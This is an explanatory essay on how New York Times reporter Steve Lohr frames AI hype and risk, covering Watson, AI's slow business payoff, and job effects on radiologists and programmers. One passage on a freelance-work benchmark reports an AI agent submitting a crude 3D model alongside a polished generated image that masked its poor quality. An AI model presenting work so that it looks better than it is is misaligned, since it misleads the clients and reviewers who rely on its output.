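# How Steve Lohr's New York Times Reporting Treats AI Risk and AI Hype

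## Who Steve Lohr is and how a reporter's stance can be read

Steve Lohr is a New York Times reporter who has covered technology, business and economics for more than three decades. His articles on artificial intelligence mostly examine whether the tools earn back what companies spend on them and how they affect workers. These subjects involve him in debates about both AI risk and AI hype. The risks range from lost jobs and unfair decisions to the possibility that people could lose control of AI altogether. Hype means claims, hopeful or fearful, about a technology's power, speed or effects that go beyond the evidence. Lohr seldom takes a side openly in either debate, since news reporters at the Times leave that to columnists. Readers have to infer his views from what he covers, whom he quotes and how he words his own sentences.

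### From Microsoft to "Data-ism"

Lohr spent a decade as a foreign correspondent and had short stints as an editor before turning to technology in the early 1990s, according to *Steve Lohr*, a Simon & Schuster author page that reproduces his Times biography. His postings were Tokyo, Manila and London. Edge, a website for essays by scientists and writers, also records a 1998 Pulitzer nomination for his coverage of Microsoft's antitrust battle with the US government. In such cases, courts decide whether a dominant company has used its power to shut out rivals, and reporters spend months on market shares, contracts and sworn testimony. Lohr plausibly got his habit of asking who profits from a technology and what proof there is from this work, but that is only a guess.

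In 2013 Lohr shared the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting with a team of Times colleagues. Fortune's *The New York Times gets its Pulitzer for picking on Apple* (2013) reprinted the board's citation, which honored their work on Apple and other technology companies for illustrating "the darker side of a changing global economy for workers and consumers." The harms in that citation come from business practices rather than failures of the technology itself.

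Lohr was still covering these subjects in 2025. Prowly's *Steve Lohr*, an entry in a media database, lists nine of his articles from that year. Four are about antitrust, including an obituary of the lawyer who led Microsoft's side of the 1990s fight. The other five involve AI: radiologists, the teaching of computer science, corporate AI spending that has yet to pay off, a United Nations meeting, and layoffs at IBM, a company he has written about for decades. A note under Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) gives his beat as "technology and its impact on the economy, jobs and the workplace."

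Lohr has also written two books, and World Science Festival's *Steve Lohr* gives their dates. *Go To* (2001) is a history of computer programming told through the people who did it. *Data-ism* (2015) is more useful here because it covers an earlier wave of enthusiasm for clever software. That wave was about "big data", which meant collecting digital information on a huge scale and letting software find patterns that could guide decisions.

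Lohr's book *Data-ism* starts in an intensive-care unit at Emory University Hospital. A typical 20-bed unit generates an estimated 160,000 data points a second, far more than any doctor or nurse can take in, and software can find patterns in them. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Data-ism* (2015) judged that Lohr was "not a mere cheerleader" and noted his warnings about privacy, the parts of life that can't be quantified, and complex algorithms that make harmful, mistaken predictions. The Times ran an excerpt that March, Lohr's *On the Case at Mount Sinai, It's Dr. Data* (2015), in which he handles a big claim in his typical way. He attributes the goal of turning medicine into "an information science" to Eric Schadt, a biologist at Mount Sinai, and adds in his own voice only that several major medical schools are moving the same way.

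He made the case in the first person in Porchlight Books' *Data Capitalism*, an essay on the book's theme. He argued that managers have long relied on financial results, which mostly describe the last few months. Data from sensors, phones and websites, analyzed by software that came largely out of AI research, would let them see the present and some of the future. His main example is McKesson, a drug distributor that ships about 240 million pills a day. By analyzing product, location and transport data, it cut the inventory moving through its network by $1 billion. The example shows that such savings are possible, but it covers one company and includes no estimate of what ordinary cost-cutting would have saved, so it is little evidence of what most firms will achieve.

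Lohr wanted readers to "see the substance behind the salesmanship," but he was more guarded about timing. He expected data-driven management to take time, at a pace that would depend less on data scientists than on ordinary managers, who first had to become curious about data. He reminded readers that nearly all the bold predictions of the 1990s about the internet's effect on media, advertising and retail came true about a decade later, years after the stock-market bubble had burst. "Nearly all" is generous, since people remember the forecasts that worked out. Still, his distinction between the direction of a change and its date is useful when reading his later work on AI.

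Lohr also had doubts about big data as a method. He cautioned that a firm may measure whatever is easiest to measure and miss what it needs to know. He thought intuition deserved a place because, at its best, it sums up a great deal of experience that nobody has yet put into numbers. Data should guide decisions, in his view, but letting it dictate them was a pitfall. He named privacy and surveillance as dangers, compared big data with fire and cars, which also do harm, and concluded that "the risks seem manageable and the potential benefits enormous."

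That is an unusually direct statement for him, but he was writing about the data analysis of the mid-2010s. The comparison with fire and cars also assumes that people will go on deciding what the tool does. Lohr states this assumption himself (humans "must decide how the technology is used"), and people who fear a loss of control over AI reject it. The essay is good evidence of how he thought about an earlier technology, but it doesn't establish what he thinks of AI.

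### What a frame is

His news articles contain nothing so direct, so a reader has to look at how they frame their subject. In a much-cited definition, the political communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", or more noticeable or memorable, in a way that favors a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Entman's example was American news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, passed moral judgment on them and presented US support for the other side as the solution. A text need not do all four of these things, and many sentences do none of them.

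Wording alone can change people's choices. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same programs by how many people would die, so that the certain option meant 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

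Coverage of the IBM layoffs of November 2025 is a small example of this. The company said the cuts would affect "a low single-digit percentage" of its workforce. TelecomLive's *IBM to cut thousands of workers amid AI boom*, which has the same headline as Lohr's article but no byline, opens with "thousands of workers" before giving IBM's percentage and its headcount of 270,000. One percent of 270,000 is 2,700 people, so both descriptions are true, but they leave rather different impressions.

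Entman looked for frames in keywords, stock phrases, images, sources and sentences that reinforce one another, and in what a text leaves out. For a single reporter's work over many years, it is practical to look in four places.

- **Choice of subject.** Of the five AI articles on Prowly's list, four are about work, training for work, or returns on spending. Only the one on the United Nations takes the dangers of AI as its announced topic. The list is a selection and may be lopsided.
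- **Choice of sources.** MIT's *Countries Consider A.I.'s Dangers and Benefits at U.N* (2025), a notice about that same article, records that it featured the economist Daron Acemoglu, who warned that AI aimed at automation could increase inequality. So even a story about global dangers had an economist in it. But MIT was publicizing its own professor, and the notice is no guide to the balance of voices in the article.
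- **The reporter's own sentences.** These are the best evidence, because Lohr cannot have borrowed the opinion from a source. In the radiology article a Mayo Clinic executive, John Halamka, predicts that within five years it will be malpractice not to use AI. That opinion is Halamka's. The label "an A.I. optimist", which warns the reader to allow for his enthusiasm, is Lohr's.
- **What he leaves out.** Entman thought omissions could matter as much as inclusions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he argued, American news offered war soon or sanctions with war later, and negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up because no one in the political elite was pressing for it. For an individual reporter this is the weakest kind of evidence. Every article leaves out nearly everything, so a gap means something only where the subject of the article gave readers a reason to expect the missing matter.

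### One sentence, read closely

A sentence in Lohr's own voice in the radiology article shows how this works: "The predicted extinction of radiologists provides a telling case study." Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made that prediction in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

By writing "predicted," Lohr attributes the claim to someone else. He has already reported that radiologists are still in high demand, so the reader knows how the prediction turned out. "Extinction" is Lohr's own word, and it makes the error look bigger. In the remarks he quotes, Hinton talks about training and performance and never quite says that the profession will disappear, although one could fairly take him to mean that.

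The most important word is "telling," which Lohr uses to present one medical specialty as evidence about jobs in general. He has a reason to choose radiology, since it accounts for about three-fourths of the more than 1,000 AI applications that the Food and Drug Administration has approved for medicine. If AI were going to displace a group of doctors quickly, this is where one would look. But in calling the example "telling," Lohr passes over the question of whether a highly trained specialist can stand in for a clerk or a junior programmer.

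In Entman's terms, Lohr defines the problem here as a forecast that went too far, and he reinforces this elsewhere in the piece with "forecast of doom" and "job killer." He does report that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies now expect AI to overtake people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, but no one in the article argues their case at any length. Entman distinguishes between scattering a few opposing facts through a story and giving a rival interpretation equal prominence. Lohr's article does the former, which a reporter can do while following every rule of objectivity.

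Lohr probably treats a sweeping forecast about jobs as something to check against a real workplace, and he probably enjoys it when the forecast fails. One cannot infer that he thinks AI is weak or expects radiologists to be safe forever, and his verdict on the technology's effect on jobs starts with the words "So far."

### Where the reading can go wrong

A frame in one article is not reliable evidence of what its writer believes. Lohr may have taken it from his sources, an editor, or the way business journalists usually tell this kind of story. A pattern across many articles is better evidence. Entman locates frames in the communicator, the text, the reader and the surrounding culture, and warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

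The rules of news reporting keep some of Lohr's views out of his articles. Columnists can argue for their own views. Ezra Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, writes that "of course companies will want to replace human beings" and then makes his own forecast, which he hedges with the "probably" in the title. A news reporter who reaches the same conclusion has to find facts and speakers that lead the reader to it. So when Lohr quotes an economist who doubts predictions of mass unemployment, he may agree, or he may want an expert on the record. He has more room to give his own views in books and interviews. Small Business Advocate's *Steve Lohr* lists several radio-style conversations with him, including one titled "The good and bad of AI for small business."

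Headlines deserve extra caution, because editors usually write them. The radiology article ran online as "Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon" and in print as "A.I. Gives Help, Not Pink Slips, To Radiologists." The online headline is about when a machine might do the job, while the print headline is about whether anyone got fired. Lohr's text fits the print headline better, since the doctors he interviewed use AI all day. Similarly, the Times headline on IBM's job cuts placed them "Amid A.I. Boom", while Bloomberg's *IBM to Cut Thousands of Roles in Focus on Software Growth* (2025) covered the same announcement without mentioning AI in the headline. "Amid" suggests a cause without asserting one, and it would be unfair to attribute that suggestion to the reporter.

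When Lohr doesn't write about a story, it may only be because a colleague covered it. Three days after the IBM announcement, Noam Scheiber (2025), in *Mass Layoffs Are Scary*, wrote about Amazon's 14,000 corporate job cuts and the fear that AI was behind them. If Lohr wrote nothing about Amazon that week, his silence needn't reflect a view of the layoffs. The same applies to the more frightening scenarios about AI, which other Times writers cover.

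The newspaper also has a stake in AI. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they used millions of its articles without permission to build their AI systems. The companies answer that training is fair use, a US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The US government sided with OpenAI in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). Microsoft has asked the court for a judgment in its favor. The news organizations have asked the judge not to rule that training is fair use (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). As of November 2, 2026, the court had not yet ruled, and publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

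The lawsuit gives the Times a real conflict of interest, but it explains little about Lohr's coolness toward AI companies. It does not clearly give the paper a reason to favor such coverage, because a publisher claiming damages does better if chatbots are powerful products that take readers and revenue from journalism. Articles about AI failing to pay off do not help that case much. Lohr was also cautious about technology forecasts long before the suit, as the big-data essay shows.

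The latest AI article traceable to Lohr is the IBM one, which Prowly credits to him. Bloomberg's report dates the announcement to November 4, 2025. Searches turn up no AI article of his from 2026. He may still be writing, since databases and searches miss things, but the available articles show his stance only up to late 2025.

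## Claims that AI will quickly transform business

Lohr's articles on AI in business keep returning to one argument, whether the product is a quiz-show computer or a chatbot. He never sets it out in one place, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. A striking demonstration proves that a machine can do one thing well, under the conditions of the demonstration.
2. A business profits only if the machine is reliable on the firm's own, messier work, and if people change how they do that work.
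3. With earlier technologies, such as personal computers and the internet, those changes took years.
4. AI will therefore pay off slowly, but it will pay off.

The argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what an AI system can do on a given task, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into everyday use, including the changes in work that make it profitable. A company may get nothing from AI because the system isn't good enough, or because the company hasn't learned to use a good one. Lohr tends not to separate these explanations, but they lead to different forecasts, since better AI fixes the first problem and may do little about the second.

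### Watson after the quiz show

Lohr's longest-running example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champion Ken Jennings at "Jeopardy!" in February 2011. Contestants on the show hear a clue, often punning or roundabout, and race to buzz in with the answer. Watson searched stored reference works, Wikipedia entries and electronic books for possible answers, scored each against the evidence in those texts, and buzzed when its best answer scored high enough. The game suits this method because the answer to almost every clue is a name or short phrase already written down somewhere.

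Lohr marked the match's fifth anniversary in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence Unfolds in Small Steps* (2016). His opening sentence called the win "a stunning achievement that suggested limitless horizons." But IBM was already struggling to sell the technology, and Lohr wrote that new technology "typically comes in short steps rather than giant leaps." He repeated his big-data essay's comparison with the web, where the predictions of the 1990s came true a decade late. He also quoted the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, who thought AI would rank with the steam engine or electricity but would take "decades" to get there.

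By the time of Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021), IBM had given up most of its medical plans. David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the Watson team, had warned colleagues at the start that the machine found word patterns for a trivia game and might fail a second-grade reading test. He told Lohr that this "wasn't the marketing message." IBM chose cancer as its big project anyway. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled proposing something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, and being told he didn't understand.

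At the University of North Carolina, the oncologists had seen the quiz show and assumed that Watson was an answer machine, while IBM's engineers struggled with gaps in the genetic data. The two groups "talked past each other for about a year," the cancer center's former head said. They eventually used Watson to search thousands of research papers for gene mutations that matched a patient's genetic profile, and it sometimes found treatments that the doctors might have missed. But the tool was not useful or flexible enough to sell, and IBM dropped it at the end of 2020.

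The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted Watson to go further and serve as a bedside tool that would read patients' records and recommend treatment. Watson had trouble with doctors' notes and patient histories. Then the hospital changed its electronic records system, and Watson could no longer access the data. MD Anderson closed the project after spending $62 million over four years.

Lohr himself concluded from Watson's story that AI's spread through the economy, "it turns out, will be more step-by-step evolution than cataclysmic revolution." Watson supports only part of this forecast about a whole technology. Its story is good evidence that winning a game does not qualify a system to treat cancer, but we can infer little from it about how fast hospitals would adopt a system that *could* read a doctor's notes, because IBM never had one to offer. ChatGPT, which works quite differently,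 came out sixteen months after he wrote this.

The article also includes the hopeful half of his argument. By then, Watson had become a set of tools for jobs like answering customer questions and processing payments, and IBM claimed Watson had 40,000 customers. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tested it for the Times and found that it matched, and sometimes beat, services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard language tasks.

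### Why chatbots failed at arithmetic

Ferrucci appears again in Lohr's July 2024 article "A.I. Can Write Poetry, but It Struggles With Math," this time in a discussion of reliability. The Malaysian newspaper The Star (2024) reprinted the article.

"Likelihood is not accuracy," Lohr wrote. A chatbot writes by predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. This works for 7 × 8, because the answer appears many times in its training text. Hardly any text contains 4,837 × 6,192. Working out the answer, 29,950,704, takes sixteen small multiplications and a lot of carrying, and a single mistake makes it wrong. A chatbot of that period, working only from likely continuations, might well produce a number of about the right size with wrong digits in the middle. A near miss like that would be fine in a poem but not in arithmetic.

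Developers got around the problem by giving the calculations to other software. Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, had its AI tutor send many numerical problems to a calculator program, and ChatGPT did the same for large multiplications and divisions. Ferrucci pointed out that banks, air traffic controllers and supply chains still depended on software built on fixed rules, because such work demands "painful precision." He had a commercial reason to make this point, since his company sells software that combines language models with fixed rules, but banks do need accurate calculations.

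Lohr's 2024 article on chatbots' weakness at math dated quickly, because AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Lohr did report that chatbots were improving, and that OpenAI's newest model had scored nearly 64 percent on a test of visual and mathematical problems, up from 58 percent. But he also quoted a computer scientist who said that chatbots "were never designed to do it," which makes the weakness sound permanent. The print headline, *When It Comes to Math, A.I. Is Dumb*, was cruder than anything in his text.

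The concern about reliability still applies, even though the example no longer does. Mathematics is unusually well suited to a brilliant but unreliable model, because a program can check every line of a formal proof and reject errors. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passed such a check, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). No program can check a cancer treatment plan or a reply to an angry customer in the same way, so a model's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how far a hospital or a call center can trust it.

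### "It has yet to pay off"

Lohr makes the argument most fully in *Companies are pouring billions into AI. It has yet to pay off* (August 2025). The article begins with the "productivity paradox" of the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on computers but economists could find little gain in output per worker. Discussing the article on his blog, Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 version: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

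Lohr saw the same paradox in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. According to the consultancy McKinsey, nearly eight in ten companies used it, and just as many reported "no significant bottom-line impact." If both figures describe the same group of companies, at least about six in ten used the technology without a significant effect on profit, and at most about two in ten saw one. Companies that reported no significant impact could still have saved money, but too little to make a clear difference to their overall profits.

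IDC, a research firm, expected businesses to invest $61.9 billion in generative AI in 2025, up 94 percent from 2024. But S&P Global surveyed more than 1,000 managers and found that 42 percent of companies were abandoning most of their AI pilot projects by the end of 2024, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Its analyst blamed technical problems and "human factors" such as resistance from employees and customers. Gartner, an advisory firm known for charting "hype cycles," predicted that AI would reach the bottom of a "trough of disillusionment" in 2026 and then become a proven tool.

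USAA, an insurer and bank for military families, gave its 16,000 customer service workers an AI assistant that finds answers to specific questions. USAA said the workers liked the assistant, but the company had no figure for the financial return, "if any," as Lohr put it. It also planned to keep people answering its phone calls, which number about 200,000 a day.

JPMorgan Chase had moved further. By August 2025, two years after it blocked ChatGPT as a security risk, about 200,000 of its employees had an AI assistant. Roughly half used it regularly and reported saving up to four hours a week. If all 100,000 of them saved four hours, the bank would gain the working time of 10,000 full-time employees. But four hours is the top of the range and the workers' own estimate, and the saved time becomes profit only if the bank gets more done or hires fewer people. Lori Beer, the bank's chief information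 officer, had probably shut down hundreds of AI projects. She called that smart and said many of them left code and ideas that other projects used. Her account is a reason to doubt that S&P Global's 42 percent measures failure, since a firm that tries many projects cheaply will drop most of them.

Lohr remarks that the winners so far were "the suppliers of AI technology and advice." Several of his own sources belong to that group. Wladawsky-Berger describes McKinsey's report as "a CEO playbook" that offered AI agents, programs that carry out multistep work on their own, as the way out of the paradox. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher, says in the article that AI's raw power will not determine how quickly it transforms the economy. Near the end, where McAfee calls early failures unsurprising, Lohr discloses that McAfee co-founded Workhelix, an AI consulting firm. Lohr should have disclosed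 this when he first quoted McAfee, because consultants benefit when companies believe that AI works and that they need help with it.

The numbers could still be right despite this interest. Executives who approved the spending have little reason to play down the results, so their disappointment is fairly credible. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey by economists at central banks and universities, found much the same. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, and nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

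### The evidence in late 2026

More than a year after Lohr's article, Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made the case more harshly than Lohr had. In Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, from October 2026, he wrote that AI had "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech." Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, describes Slok's evidence. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stock index, and a Federal Reserve measure of productivity showed no visible lift from AI. Between early 2023 and early 2026, margins rose from around 15 percent to 25 percent at the seven companies and stayed near 10 percent at the rest (Fortune, 2026).

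Such data can't support a claim as strong as "zero." AI may save a company money without raising its margin, because competition may force the company to pass the savings on to customers. Margins also depend on many other things. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that health care margins have halved since 2015, a fall that could easily hide a modest gain from AI. Flat revenue per worker is harder to reconcile with such a gain.

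Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, also judged that AI's effect on national productivity was still small, that most firms used it lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. However, they thought large, lasting gains were likely. In November, executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies had bought AI tools but had not yet worked out what to do next, which is similar to what Lohr reported in 2025.

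Sales by AI developers point the other way. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That growth suggests customers find its products useful. But the same report gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, and Slok told Fortune (2026) that the boom's profits were "being funded by investors rather than earned from customers." He also found that companies with venture capital were buying more AI while mainstream ones pulled back. The revenue shows demand, but much of it may come from young firms spending investors' money.

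The strongest evidence against a slow payoff is how much the systems have improved. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many of the failed submissions were corrupt or unfinished, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos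 5.2* (2026) put it at 41.3 percent.

Some of that rise comes from giving the agents more time and resources. In the early tests, they had an hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, a larger budget, and a separate AI critic that sent work back for revision. A business using the agents would also want the best set-up, so the later scores are probably more realistic.

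A score of 41.3 percent also means that a client would reject nearly six in ten projects, and someone has to identify them, which can be hard. For one job, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with a handsome picture of the room made with an image generator. Only a judge who opened the 3D file would have noticed how crude it was. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for human judges.

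The index also leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client. Brand and Burnham expected that even AI systems with very high scores would leave workers delegating and checking tasks, rather than automate whole professions. The index measures what AI systems can do and provides little information about how widely businesses use them. Lohr's 2025 line that AI was in most cases "still a long way from replacing workers" looks much less accurate now as a statement about what the systems can do, but his headline still correctly described most companies' financial accounts at the end of 2026.

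### Computers, electricity and AI

Whether AI's productivity gains will stay slow depends on how closely AI follows the pattern of electric power. Electric power arrived in the early 1880s, but Wladawsky-Berger notes that productivity growth did not pick up for 40 years, until manufacturers had reorganized their factories around it. By this account, people and institutions caused the delay, and better dynamos would not have shortened it much.

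Lohr chooses only successful technologies as precedents. Personal computers and the internet did transform business after a long, difficult effort, but other technologies, including Watson's cancer products, took similar effort and did not. The precedents therefore support the claim that AI will eventually transform business less than he suggests, and the test scores are better evidence for it.

Rapid improvement alone does not exempt AI from precedent, because computers were also getting faster and cheaper at a tremendous rate throughout the original productivity paradox. The more important difference is that a better AI agent can do some of the work of putting it to use, whereas a faster computer in 1985 still needed someone to write its software and reorganize the office around it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers finish software migrations that would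 otherwise have been infeasible, and a change of software was one of the reasons Watson failed at MD Anderson. Mazeika and colleagues make a related point about calculators, which automated only one task, while a system with general skills might also automate the tasks people move on to.

AI also reaches workers through computers they already have, which is how JPMorgan could go from a ban to 200,000 users in two years. A 40-year wait therefore looks very unlikely. But managers still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes and whom to trust with customers' records, however good the model is. Fast progress can even cause delay, because a firm that has just rebuilt a process around this year's model may have to rebuild it again next year.

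Businesses themselves expected modest gains. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over three years. The researchers published that forecast in February 2026, before any AI agent had successfully completed even 5 percent of the freelance projects.

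## Claims that AI will take people's jobs

In his articles about jobs, Lohr relies mainly on the idea that software can take over a task, even an important one, without eliminating the job. A task is one activity, such as reading a scan, while a job is all the tasks that an employer pays someone to do. Slow adoption of AI would also give workers time to adjust, but Lohr's idea could hold even if companies adopted AI quickly.

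### Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic

Lohr's main example is radiology, where Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace doctors. When Lohr visited the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2025, its radiology staff had grown 55 percent since that prediction, to more than 400, and the department had a 40-person AI team. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist there, used to measure kidney volume largely by hand, with an on-screen ruler and some guesswork. She helped design a program that does it instantly, saving her 15 to 30 minutes each time. She was happy to let the software take the measurements but wasn't ready to let it interpret the results.

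David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, told Lohr that predictions of job losses often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do." Radiologists, for example, read scans, but they also advise surgeons, talk to patients and interpret suspicious tissue in light of a patient's medical history.

Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a partial defense at best, because he had told people to stop training radiologists, which is advice about the whole job. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton said it, says Hinton was an expert on whether AI could read images, but not on how many doctors to train. Hinton had also allowed ten years at most for his prediction to come true, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said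 radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and that period had ended by the end of 2026.

Radiology has grown more slowly nationwide than at Mayo, but pay and hiring don't suggest that the occupation is dying. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by only about 10 percent over the decade. Still, their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and employers had trouble filling vacancies.

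The difference between tasks and jobs can't fully explain why radiologists have kept their jobs. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI took over all of it, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many cases, and a hospital with a fixed number of cases would need only two-thirds of its radiologists. If cases rose 25 percent, as they did between 2018 and early 2025, it would still need only 83 percent of them. A third of radiologists, or a sixth with the higher caseload, could therefore lose their jobs even if AI did only part of the work. Radiologists have avoided such losses so far because AI saves them much less time than that, and because cheaper, faster imaging has helped to increase the demand for scans. Lohr attributes the strong demand for radiologists to the complexity of their work and says little about the number of scans.

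### Do the rules protect radiologists?

Lohr called radiology "a telling case study" for the wider debate about jobs. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, quoted that phrase and disagreed. Ben West posted the essay on December 16, 2025, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. West argued that three barriers protect radiologists whatever the software can do:

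- The law does not let patients use AI in place of a human radiologist.
- Medical providers cannot legally bill for an AI radiologist.
- Malpractice insurance does not cover one.

To test the first claim, West had the language model GPT 5.1 pick ten AI radiology products at random, then checked each one by hand. Patients could legally use none of them. Only one had a billing code, and providers could bill for it only in combination with human labor. Ten products is a small sample, and a chatbot is an odd way to choose them. But if more than about a quarter of such products were open to patients, a truly random draw of ten would include none of those less than 5 percent of the time, so the finding that patients can't legally use most of these products is probably right.

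West also noted that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a drop in demand might lower their pay without changing their number. Pay has risen, so demand probably hasn't dropped. But this doesn't refute West, because the rules would sustain demand even if the software were excellent.

A commenter called titotal replied that the more plausible threat was a hospital having other staff take the scans and send them to an AI company, rather than patients buying their own AI diagnosis. West answered that a license is what counts. The Food and Drug Administration's authorization for the first product in the sample restricts its use to certain specialists "or users with similar training," and West doubted that a business would risk using anyone else.

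Titotal's other, more damaging objection is that the rules may exist partly because the tools don't work well enough for regulators to allow them on their own. In that case, radiology is again some evidence of what AI can't do. West conceded that the products were probably no more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, which also require an exam by a licensed human, but pointed out that this is a very high bar. Another commenter, NickLaing, thought people underrate how far professions can slow automation by restricting who can do their work, and expected stronger resistance elsewhere. If so, radiologists may be more typical than West allows, though for political reasons that have little to do with the complexity of their work.

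The technical evidence is mixed. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models look for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. But on his blog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who knew of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI. Both could be right, because a separate program might beat radiologists at each narrow test while no program could describe a whole scan. More radically, Narayanan concluded that the "bundles of tasks" model may itself be incomplete, since few people could divide their own job into tasks so neatly that automating each one would automate the job.

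Gans defends radiology as a test case. He compares radiologists to the canary that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. If workers this exposed to AI are doing well, he argues, others should worry less. But radiologists are a useful test case only if other workers face similar conditions. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and most office workers have no such protection.

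### Programmers as a harder test

Nobody needs a license to write most software, and a company can use AI-written code without asking a regulator or an insurer. If a job's complexity can protect it from AI without help from the law, it should protect programmers' jobs.

Lohr covered programmers in February 2025. The Star's reprint, *Artificial intelligence is prompting an evolution, not extinction, for coders* (2025), has no byline, but a notice from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2025) names him as the author. He made the same argument about programmers that he would make about radiologists three months later. Most software engineers "do far more than churn out code," he wrote, since they also design products, track down faults and collect feedback from users. Better tools had automated some coding for decades, and demand for software and the people who make it had only grown.

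The productivity gains Lohr reported were modest. Studies in actual businesses put the gain in developers' daily productivity at 10 to 30 percent. At the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, developers reported saving an average of 4.5 hours a week, or about 11 percent of a 40-hour week. Lohr also reported a much bolder forecast from Thomas Dohmke, the head of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for developers. He expected AI to write 80 to 90 percent of corporate developers' code before long, with people directing it the way a conductor directs an orchestra.

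At Anthropic, AI has already passed Dohmke's figure. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported that October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, much as Dohmke predicted. Most firms are probably well behind, since Anthropic makes the tool and has a strong incentive to use it. Even so, the productivity figures in Lohr's article come from an earlier kind of product that mostly suggested the next line of code.

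His forecast about jobs has held up better than his numbers. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 overview by Stanford economists, cites evidence that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. Online job postings for software developers had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations.

In March 2026 the Times Magazine published a long article by Clive Thompson with the subtitle "The End of Computer Programming as We Know It." The more than 70 developers Thompson spoke to were generally optimistic, according to Willison (2026) in *Coding After Coders*, even though the subtitle sounds like the opposite of Lohr's headline. Some hoped for a Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to produce increases demand so much that people produce far more of it. Willison, one of the developers Thompson quotes,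 also gave a reason why programming might not be typical. Programmers can make an AI agent run its code to see whether it works, while a lawyer has no automatic way to check a brief for invented material.

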